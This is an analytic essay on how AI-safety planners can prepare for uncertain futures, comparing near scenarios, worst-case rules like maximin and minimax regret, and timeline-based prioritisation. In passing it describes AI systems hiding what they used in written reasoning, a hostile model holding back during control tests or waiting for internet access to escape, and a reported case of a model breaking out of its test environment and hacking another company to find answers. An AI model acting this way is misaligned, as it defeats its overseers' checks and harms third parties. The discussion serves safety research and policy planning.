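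OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built all 13 record-setting models since September 2024, and all three were already developing AI in 2022. The assumption that one of them might have a long lead has been less accurate. In March 2026, four companies' models were within 25 points of one another in a public ranking based on users' votes, according to Stanford HAI (2026). At that gap, users would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. One of the four companies, xAI, didn't exist in 2022. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored about as well on Epoch's index as the best American models had in March.

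There has been some progress on seeing inside models that the scenario didn't include. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, so a supervisor can check those steps for signs of deception. But the steps can be misleading. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint slipped into a test question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but the result is a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a view of what happens inside a model.

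A planner who had written a new near scenario in December 2025 would have had to revise different parts of it within a year. It would still be right about the training method, the leading companies, and AI being better at work a computer can check than at work that needs judgement. But its list of things AI couldn't do, and most of the tests used to draw up that list, would be badly out of date. The assumption that an American company decides for itself when to start selling its best model would be out of date too.

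## Preparing for the worst case

A planner whose near scenario goes out of date within a year might stop trying to predict the future and prepare for the most damaging one, hoping the same plan will also work for milder ones. Some people who plan this way expect things to go badly, while others expect them to go fairly well but still think the bad case is worth preparing for.

### Reasons to assume the worst

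Evidence can show that pessimists are wrong, but people can plan for a bad outcome without predicting it. Most people who fasten a seat belt don't expect to crash. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) because he thought researchers often confused several reasons for assuming the worst, and he had just noticed himself doing it. For most of these reasons, he suggests a reply to the objection that the danger is far-fetched.

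Sometimes an opponent is looking for flaws in a plan. Suppose ten clever people at Magma check every action that a hostile AI proposes, and only one possible action in a million would both fool them and do serious harm. An action chosen at random would almost certainly be safe, but the AI won't choose at random. Shlegeris would agree that the harmful action is strange, but argue that a powerful search is selecting for actions like it. To rebut this, a critic has to show that there is no such search, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find. This argument can undermine any part of a near-scenario plan that relies on dangerous actions being rare. It doesn't undermine the scenario itself, because nobody is choosing the training method or the date of transformative AI to make Magma's plan fail.

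Things can also go badly without an opponent if most of the possibilities are bad. Training could produce many different systems that all score well, and if most of them have dangerous goals, Magma will probably get one of those. Shlegeris would deny that this danger is far-fetched and would argue about the proportions. If half the systems that training might find are safe, Magma has about a 50% chance of getting a safe one, whereas an opponent choosing among them would pick a dangerous one every time. This argument lowers the estimate of Magma's chances within the near scenario. It also counts against the scenario as a prediction, since the next ten years could differ from today in far more ways than they could resemble it. But some of those ways are much more likely than others, so their number is only weak evidence against the scenario.

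Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. They design codes as if an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a code that works against an eavesdropper also works without one. Shlegeris replies on their behalf that the bad case is indeed surprising but worth solving anyway, unless someone shows that it makes the problem impossible. If Magma could find a safeguard that worked under every training method, it would have little reason to prefer one designed for today's. However, AI futures can't be neatly ranked by difficulty. AI in two years is difficult because there is so little time, while AI in twenty may be difficult because the methods are unfamiliar, so a solution to one needn't work for the other.

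Many small risks can also add up to a large one. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data in order to poison it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would happen 63% of the time. Cutting each chance to 0.1% would reduce that to about 10%. So he would still want somebody to prevent each scenario, even though he would concede that any particular one probably won't happen. The same arithmetic applies to the assumptions in a near scenario. Ten independent assumptions that are each 95% likely will all hold only 60% of the time. That is a reason to check each assumption regularly and have a fallback for it, but hardly a reason to abandon the plan.

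The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt and doesn't reply to, is that people are too optimistic, especially about how long their own projects will take. One reply is to ask how long similar projects took. If Magma expects to finish its safety tests in six months and its previous tests took twice as long as planned, it should allow a year. This may change the timetable, particularly since most forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it isn't a reason to reject the near scenario.

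(Shlegeris also mentions aiming effort where it does most good, which favours futures where success is about even and therefore points to surprisingly bad ones only for people who expect success.)

### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have turned "prepare for the worst" into exact rules for people who can list the possible futures but can't say how likely each is. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule now called maximin: choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought this too pessimistic and proposed what became minimax regret: choose the plan whose largest shortfall from the best available is smallest. If *w(c, s)* is the value of plan *c* in future *s*, the two rules are:

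*Maximin: choose the plan with the highest value of min over s of w(c, s)*

*Minimax regret: choose the plan with the lowest value of max over s of [best w available in s − w(c, s)]*

The rules disagree about the charity's two projects, on the figures we have used since the start.

| Project | Two years remain | Twenty years remain | Worst result | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train students | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
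| Fund experienced researchers | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Under maximin the charity funds the researchers, who do at least 2 points of good whatever happens. Under minimax regret it trains the students. If only two years remain, it will miss the 6 points the researchers would have achieved, but funding the researchers could mean missing 8 points in the twenty-year future.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they recommend the same choice only in special cases. He adds that minimax regret favours dividing resources when that is possible. If half the money does half the good, the charity should put about 43% of its budget into the researchers and the rest into the students, which keeps its shortfall to 3.4 points in either future. Maximin also recommends a split here, with 71% for the researchers.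 But if both options could have their worst results at the same time, as in the medical decisions Manski studies, maximin recommends putting everything into one of them, while minimax regret still recommends a split.

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices, and it isn't obvious which rule is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. The largest shortfall compared with the better option is 5 points with treatment and 7 without, so minimax regret favors treatment.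 Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, because treatment could make the worst outcome worse. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it also counts the benefits that a precaution gives up.

### When maximin is reasonable

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to argue for principles of justice that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. He didn't recommend it for every decision. Sunstein (2024) explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that Rawls thought it suited situations with three features. The chooser can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

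The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In one of his examples, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely you are to be shot, the extra $50 seems a poor reason to choose A. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threat be realistic, and argued that climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified.

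AI takeover clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and arguably the one about probabilities, given how widely specialists disagree about the danger. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and most people care about those. But how much we lose depends on the precaution. Testing for another fortnight before a release would give up little, while a permanent ban would give up most of what AI could offer. Maximin can therefore be a sensible rule for deciding on the extra tests but a bad one for deciding on the ban, even though both are meant to prevent the same catastrophe.

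This does not make the rule trivial. People may not need a theory to accept a nearly free precaution against disaster, but they often neglect such precautions. Sunstein (2006) argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when they must pay for it now and the benefits come much later.

Gardiner's examples also show that a worst case can sound realistic to careful writers and still be a bad basis for policy twenty years later. Sunstein says that the example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date, as does the philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 argument for applying maximin to nuclear power. Strict rules on the crops could have denied cheap, nutritious food to very poor people.

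### What the rule leaves out

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker must stay at home, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job. For the same reason, someone who followed the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where weighting the value of each outcome by its probability would have given nearly the same advice.

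Rawls's defenders can answer that we know plane crashes are rare, so the first condition fails and the rule doesn't apply. Sunstein accepts this defence where people really know nothing about the probabilities, but thinks such ignorance is rare. More often people can give a range, which may be enough to decide. Suppose the charity's directors can say only that the chance of AI in two years is between 10% and 50%. Training the students has the higher expected value as long as that chance is below 57%, so they don't need a more precise estimate. Under maximin they would still fund the researchers, ignoring what they know about the probability.

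The answer also depends on which futures are on the list, and someone can always imagine a worse one. If we add a future in which transformative AI arrives next month, both projects have a worst result of 0, and maximin no longer favours either. We could also add one in which a hostile government steals the researchers' plans and uses them to get round safeguards, so that the project does a point of harm. Maximin would then favour the students, even if the theft had a one-in-a-billion chance. Minimax regret favours the students throughout, because neither addition creates a large shortfall, but a far-fetched future in which the choice mattered enormously could change its result too.

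Dominitz and Manski think much of the skill in making a decision lies in drawing up a realistic list of this kind. The list can be so short that it leaves out real dangers, or so long that it ignores what we know. They advise drawing conclusions from weak assumptions first, then adding stronger ones to see how the conclusions change. But planners have no formula for deciding when a danger is realistic. If they leave out the theft because it is too unlikely, they have already made a rough judgement of its probability, so people who use maximin to avoid estimating probabilities still have to estimate some when they draw up the list.

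Another problem is that inaction also has a worst case. Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong demand for precaution forbids every option, because each one creates some risk. Magma faces this problem when it weighs action risk against inaction risk. Defenders of precaution reply that they mean only severe dangers, and that acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous. This is often true of a chemical or a drug, but it is less clear for Magma, because either choice might end in AI takeover.

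Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for pessimism. People may act as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable, or they may know the probabilities and still care more about avoiding bad results than about securing good ones. Buchak considers the second a better foundation for precaution and shows how to give worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. A simple way to do this is to take a plan's worst result and add any possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of that improvement's probability. At a 30% chance of AI in two years, training the students is then worth 0 + 0.7² × 10 = 4.9 points, and funding the researchers 2 + 0.3² × 4 = 2.4. Training the students is still better, but the two plans now tie at about a 46% chance of AI in two years instead of 57%. The directors can therefore be quite averse to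 risk and still prepare for futures in which AI arrives later.

### A hostile AI in a familiar world

Planners can combine the worst case with the near scenario by assuming the worst only about what the AI wants and keeping today's companies, laws and training methods. Shlegeris imagines disaster in a similar way. He puts less weight than Yudkowsky on an AI that discovers new physics and escapes from a sealed computer during training. He thinks a hostile AI would more likely wait until its developers connected it to the internet, which they would want to do early on for the ordinary reason that it makes them money.

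The combination makes sense because an AI with bad motives would look for weak points and the rest of the world mostly wouldn't. Suppose there are twenty ways to slip a security hole into Magma's code, and Magma blocks nineteen. If the holes came from accidents spread evenly over the twenty ways, Magma would prevent 95% of them. But a hostile system that could find the remaining way would use it, so blocking the other nineteen would gain Magma very little.

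This kind of planning, known as AI control, also means Magma doesn't have to find out its AI's goals. It can tell a model to act as a saboteur and try to get faults past the checks, then count how many the staff catch. Magma learns something about the checks this way even if the model is harmless. It learns less about how they would work against a future model that is better at sabotage, so the staff would have to repeat the exercise as abilities rise. A model that is actually hostile might also hold back during the test.

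Shlegeris warns against carrying the assumption too far. If Magma assumed that training always produced the worst possible model, it would never train anything. Once a hostile model exists, its developers should expect it to use any gap they leave. But the training process isn't designed to produce a hostile model, so the risk at that stage depends on how common such models are among those it might produce. Magma should therefore estimate the probability of hostility when it decides whether to train a system, and assume hostility when it designs the supervision.

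### What it costs, and when no plan is left

Planners who assume an AI is hostile run more checks, work more slowly and release later. Suppose, with invented figures, that Magma's system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe after three months of testing and a 1% chance after 18 months. Each month until Magma releases its system, there is also a 0.5% chance that a less careful company causes a catastrophe, which Magma's system could prevent once released. The total risk is then about 5.4% with three months of testing and 9.5% with 18. If the other company's monthly chance is only 0.1%, the total risk is 4.3% with three months and 2.8% with 18, so Magma should take the 18 months. Magma can't use maximin to choose, because the worst result of either schedule is a catastrophe. When no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, planners have to go back to estimating probabilities.

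Precautions also compete for the same resources. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for harms almost certain to happen. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. In his later essay, he nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as one such case and accepts that we may take too many precautions.

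Opponents of regulation sometimes make the reverse mistake. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI, discusses law professor John McGinnis's claim that substantial benefits from AI are certain while there is no consensus that it threatens our existence. Disagreement about a danger doesn't show that it is small, and the benefits of systems nobody has built yet are uncertain too. A fair comparison would estimate a range for both the danger and the benefits. It would also separate benefits that a precaution destroys from those it only delays, since a medicine that arrives a year late can't help people who die that year but can still help later patients.

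Some worst-case assumptions are so pessimistic that no plan looks better than any other. If Magma assumes that its AI is hostile, can deceive every test and can break out of any computer, no way of using the AI is safe. That may still be useful to know, because Magma might learn that it has to limit what the AI can reach, use a weaker system, or press for an industry-wide slowdown, just as a cryptographer who can't find a code that survives eavesdropping learns to keep eavesdroppers off the line. Each of these steps changes the situation so that the assumption no longer has to hold. But if Magma also assumes that every limit will fail, every weaker system is just as dangerous and no competitor will ever slow down, it can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one. It then has to relax whichever assumption has the least evidence and plan for the hardest case in which it can still do something.

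## Preparing for the futures where success looks achievable

If some futures are hopeless whatever anyone does, it makes sense to work on the ones where a plan could succeed. A planner who drops the assumptions that make every plan fail is already doing this. But people who follow this rule carelessly end up working on futures that would have gone well without them, or believing that a future will happen because it is the only one they know how to save.

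### Easy problems and useful work

The charity should care how much its work raises the chance of success, which may be very little where that chance is already high. If any competent company would solve the alignment problem in the course of making a product that works, the charity's researchers would probably solve it too, but the world would be no better for their work. Similarly, a tutor who wants as many pupils as possible to pass an exam shouldn't spend the last evening with those who are already sure to pass.

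In the usual model, effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. Yudkowsky described it in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by his institute, MIRI. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to trade goods in poor countries, and its head isn't worried that people might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber hopes that tactful advice from Coral, a security expert, could raise the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral answers with the multiplicative model. If the odds against the project are a million to one, good advice might cut them to 200,000 to one. That is five times better, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

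In symbols:

*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

If each unit of work adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of success, a little more work raises the chance of success, *p*, by an amount proportional to *p(1 − p)*. This gain is greatest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as success becomes either certain or hopeless.

Christiano disagrees with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but likes measuring progress in this way, partly because optimists and pessimists can then agree on the size of a breakthrough. A breakthrough that cuts an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% might cut a pessimist's from 99% to 98%, which roughly halves the odds of disaster in both cases. Another commenter in the same discussion offered a justification for the curve. Suppose alignment research must reach a certain quality to succeed, and uncertainty about how good it will be follows the logistic distribution,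 which looks much like a bell curve. If extra work shifts the whole distribution upwards, each unit of work adds the same amount to *x* wherever the threshold lies.

The curve is still an assumption. The chance of success may not change so smoothly with effort when a problem needs one missing insight or a treaty needs the signature of one reluctant country.

To compare futures, a planner also has to multiply by the chance that each one is real. Here are three imaginary worlds, with invented figures:

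| World | Chance that it is the real one | Chance of success in it | Value of a little work | Gain if work doubles the odds | Gain if work multiplies the odds by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 0.024 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.050 | 3.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | 0.014 | 1.4 points | 13.9 points |

The middling world is the least likely of the three, but a little work is worth about twice as much there as in the easy world and three and a half times as much as in the hard one. Someone who picked the world with the best chance of success would choose the easy one. The best target also depends on how much work is available, as the last column shows. A government that could multiply the odds by 20 should aim at the hard world, where it could turn near-certain failure into an even chance. The charity can't do that, so its best target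 is the middling world.

### Convenient assumptions

Suppose Coral, a pessimist, is 90% sure that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is one in a thousand, but thinks there is a 10% chance that she has misjudged the problem and the true figure is 50%. By the formula, a little work is worth about 28 times as much in the world where she is wrong. Oddly, she should therefore act almost entirely as if she were wrong, even though she still believes she is right.

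Yudkowsky thinks people who try this soon lose touch with reality. In the dialogue, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, because otherwise Amber can't win. Coral might accept one such assumption in a lifetime, but Amber admits to making one whenever victory looks unlikely enough. Yudkowsky repeated the warning in 2022, when he had come to think humanity's chances of survival were close to zero. He advised people to "die with dignity", meaning that they should keep improving those chances without pretending they were better than they were.

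His main worry was that people seldom stop at one convenient assumption. Suppose the charity's directors assume that AI will take ten years, that today's alignment methods will keep working, that the leading company will be careful, that governments will cooperate, and that nobody will steal the best models. If each assumption independently has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is less than 8% (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). A plan that raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points if all five were true, and did nothing otherwise, would add only 3.9 points overall. A plan that added 5 points whatever happened would be better. The directors could easily miss this, because each assumption seemed reasonable when they made it and nobody tracked how many they had made.

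Yudkowsky also expects any lucky break to come from somewhere nobody predicted, and he thinks the people best placed to use it will be those who have been working on the problem as it really is. Those who have bet on one particular miracle may have used up money and goodwill that others needed, and may have dismissed good objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He even claims that a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working in such an unfamiliar field really has none. This claim is hard to accept, and he supports it by comparing the field to rocketry and computer security rather than by counting how often such schemes have worked.

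The warning is a reason to estimate the second column of the table honestly and to recalculate it whenever the plan starts to depend on something new, but it doesn't refute the formula.

Planners also can't avoid assumptions altogether. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compares them to a card player who is losing badly, works out which cards could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish agrees that people shouldn't adopt "comfortable improbabilities", but distinguishes these from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival requires both a reliable test for deception in AI and a government willing to act on the results. A researcher can sensibly build the test while doubting that the government will act, because every route to survival needs a willing government. But if a better test might persuade an unwilling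 government, a researcher who assumes a willing one to avoid the extra work is adopting a comfortable improbability.

Several readers objected that planners, unlike card players, don't know what is in the deck. Someone who is convinced they have found the only way out may do something drastic that closes off other ways out that nobody has noticed. Ladish replied that finding real ways out is very hard, admitted not knowing any, and was working on things that a way out might require. This use of the idea is modest and probably safe.

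### Surviving by luck

In 2023 Karnofsky disagreed with Yudkowsky about where on the curve the world is. He put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the groups working to prevent it hardly grew and nobody made a surprising discovery. He called success under those conditions "success without dignity". If he is right, ordinary work is still worth doing. When the chance of success is 10%, a little work achieves 36% of what it would at 50%, compared with only 0.4% when the chance is one in a thousand.

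Karnofsky reached this view by nearcasting. He assumed developers would still use the training methods of the time, in which a model first learned to predict text and people then rewarded it for good answers, and asked how things might turn out well. Developers would first need safe AI of roughly human ability. With luck, a model trained on so much human writing would already have the concept of doing what its supervisor means, and a little more training would be enough to make it act on that concept. Companies might also catch most cheating with simple measures, such as rewarding some AI systems for exposing the faults of others.

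Somebody would then have to stop careless or malicious people from releasing more dangerous systems. Karnofsky thought any of three developments might be enough. The safe systems might find a cheap alignment method that everyone could adopt, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict controls. They might also become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable AI. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one would happen 49% of the time. A plan that needed all three would work less than 1% of the time. Karnofsky's story is therefore more robust than one that needs five assumptions to hold, although it also relies on luck.

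Similar arithmetic weakens his case. He discussed three main objections: that AI might quickly outgrow its supervisors, that it might not reach human level without forming ambitious goals of its own, and that a few hostile systems might do irreparable damage even if safe ones outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 22%. That is compatible with his estimate of more than 10%, but it is still low.

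Karnofsky was encouraged that the models of 2023 had learned mostly from text, with little training that rewarded results. He guessed that such training would increase, and developers now do a great deal of it. He worried that rewarding results without checking the steps would teach models to deceive, and a recent incident fits that worry. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers.

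Karnofsky's position on the curve also affects the work he recommends. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to favour buying time and looking for brilliant researchers, though he suspects that some of them just dislike the alternatives. If success is merely uncertain, improving security, explaining the risks clearly and earning regulators' trust also help. He compares the likely result to a bed net full of holes: the person sleeping under it may still avoid malaria.

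### A plan for a better future

Karnofsky asked how the world might survive without behaving much better than it does now. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, instead assumes much better behavior. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

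They let American leaders make only good choices. Everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it pays, as Astral Codex Ten, whose author did some of the writing, explains. The main steps are:

1. Around 2029, a US president offers China a deal. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and put them in licensed data centres that both can inspect. The authors think they could find about 98.5% of existing chips.
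2. Both countries forbid runaway AI research. Companies publish how they train their models, so outsiders can check for dangers and competitors can catch up. Customers' conversations stay private.
3. In the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI ability in step. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts.
4. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watch them.
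5. Developers build superintelligence in 2040. In the real world, the authors would extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved.

Each side also keeps a way to disable or destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. For example, the US might build its new ones in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither side could use a decade's worth of new chips to race faster than before.

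Kokotajlo supports the delay because he thinks a few months won't be enough to solve alignment. A deceptive system could hide its faults until it was too late, so developers can't rely on fixing problems as they appear, and they will probably have to stop and restart several times. He thinks humans would more likely than not lose control in a race. Waiting too long is also dangerous. The New START nuclear treaty lapsed in 2026 after years of tension, and a deal on AI could collapse too. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and methods improve, dangerous AI will eventually need too little hardware for inspectors to find. Society would still change quickly during the slowdown, since in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

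80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that it is still good to recommend what would actually help, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Low odds of adoption alone are not a reason to ignore Plan A, because its supporters are trying to raise them. Suppose catastrophe has a 55% chance without the plan and a 15% chance with it. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 10% to 12% would cut the overall risk by 0.8 percentage points, a large reduction for one campaign. The argument fails if no campaign can raise the odds, and most of the plan's critics think politics will prevent its adoption.

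### Could it happen?

Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Dave Friedman makes the most detailed criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that fearing the same disaster doesn't give two rivals a bargain they can both accept. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to research and time to catch up, which Washington would refuse. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't solve this, because they only show whether each side is keeping a deal it already wants.

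Friedman also thinks the proposal assumes each country can take on the other's strengths. In it, America suddenly directs its industry as China does, although Congress, the courts and private owners would all have a say, and China becomes as open to auditors as America. The proposal treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their voters and interests. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy might also tempt someone to strike first in a crisis. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers and limited inspections of civilian data centres.

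Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, grants that a deal both sides could accept will be hard to find, but points out that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. There is some recent support for this, since few people expected the US government to take a leading AI model off the market, as it did in June 2026. But that was one government acting alone, so it is weak evidence about whether two rivals could agree.

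The scenario also mixes hopes with forecasts. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts they should aim for and which are there for realism. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a frightened government would leave AI companies in private hands. If the government took them over, the wise president might not need the companies' cooperation, but the plan's goal of spreading power among many developers would be harder to achieve.

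The authors' replies make Plan A less dependent on everything going right. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that it will never happen exactly as written. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, argues that verification and openness would achieve a good deal even if governments did the rest badly. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which is closer to Friedman's gradual approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a similar aim, also includes a series of smaller steps towards the final agreement.

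Even if the negotiation goes perfectly, Plan A is worth adopting only if alignment is too hard to solve during a race but easy enough to solve before the agreement breaks down. This is the middling world in the earlier table. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If that risk is the same every year, the agreement has a 72% chance of staying intact for five years, 52% for ten and 27% for twenty. Soares doubts that people and AI working together would find the right answer at all, though he thinks the attempt might produce enough warning signs to persuade governments to shut development down. Mowshowitz agrees that adopting the plan would be a large mistake if superintelligence is decades away.

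A funder can support parts of the plan without settling any of this. The devices for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. By the project's own assessment, much of the essential work is behind schedule or hasn't begun. A planner who assumes today's politics will continue has little reason to pay for the devices, but if a crisis made both governments willing to negotiate, they would need them almost immediately.

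## Preparing for the futures where effort changes most

Planners who look for achievable futures often favour later dates, as Plan A does, because extra time makes success more likely. Those who ask where their own work would make the most difference often favour early dates. Many in this second group therefore prepare for the same future as someone who picks the one most like the present, so the two rules can seem to agree.

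### Why early arrival attracts effort

If transformative AI arrives in two years, hardly anyone will have worked on the danger except the people working on it now, so each person's work matters more. The danger is probably greater too, because there will have been less time to reduce it. Today's planners also already know most of the companies, officials and training methods involved, so less of their work will be misdirected.

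In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney adds a reason to prepare for early AI that applies to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely overall. Suppose early AI has a 10% chance of happening and causes a catastrophe 40% of the time, while later AI causes one 5% of the time. Early AI then accounts for 4 of the 8.5 percentage points of total risk, nearly half. Delaney also thinks it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the other way round.

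These arguments are mostly about time and danger, and only the one about familiar companies and methods depends on similarity to the present. An unknown company could reach transformative AI next year by a new method. Few people would have prepared for that and it might be very dangerous, but it would look little like today. If transformative AI arrived next month instead, the world would be almost exactly as it is now, but nobody would have time to change much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not be ready in time, and advises starting at once with whatever people can do quickly. So leverage can't simply keep rising as the arrival date gets closer, because each kind of work needs some minimum time to achieve anything.

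### Cotton-Barratt's two answers

Cotton-Barratt put the argument in mathematical form in 2015. His comparison of early and later AI, described above, multiplies three ratios: how probable each is, how relevant today's work would be to it, and how much work it will receive in total. The last ratio matters because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand, so each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of success, and one extra researcher-year adds less when the total is large. If early AI gets 1,000 researcher-years of preparation and later AI gets 10,000, an extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of success on the early problem.

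His colleagues' median estimates gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work on early AI was more than three times as valuable, even though early AI was less likely.

A second model in the same report gives the opposite answer. In this model, work attracts more work. If somebody's effort makes a field 1% larger and the field grows exponentially, it stays 1% larger until the deadline, whenever that is. Later work by others no longer dilutes the contribution, so its value depends on how much work people have already done. The median guess was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

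Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other. The charity's two projects match the models quite closely. Paying experienced researchers is direct work, as in the first model, while training students who go on to train other students fits the second.

Guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, so with the other medians unchanged, the first model's answer could be anything from about 0.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt also used "soon" to mean within 20 years, or by 2035. Most of today's argument is about whether AI will come in two years or ten, and both dates fall within that early period.

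### Arrival by 2027, 2035 or 2045

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor made a finer comparison in Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines, using full automation of AI research as their milestone.

If transformative AI is built by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it. Few industries outside software will have adopted AI widely, and there will be no binding international agreement. These conditions are almost identical to the near scenario, and the end of 2027 is little more than a year away.

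By the end of 2035, other companies or a government project might lead, perhaps after a slump in which today's methods stopped improving. China might have overtaken the United States. People would have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as good as the models of early 2026. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress beyond human level would probably be slower. Slower progress might leave a long period in which people could use AI workers of roughly human ability and still control them.

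MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways to help:

*Value of the future = chance of avoiding AI takeover × value of the future if takeover is avoided*

Safety researchers try to raise the first term, while people who work on preventing AI-assisted coups or keeping public debate honest try to raise the second. Each kind of work gains from the other's success, because preventing an AI takeover does little good if a dictator then rules forever, and a plan for a better society does no good if AI has taken over. People who argue for short timelines usually ask only how much they could reduce the risk of takeover in those futures, but they also need to ask how good those futures would be if takeover were avoided.

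### What a saved future would be worth

To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and estimated the chance of reaching such a future if takeover is avoided. They broke this chance into four steps, each conditional on the ones before. Each cell below lists Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
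|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Some people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining go well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
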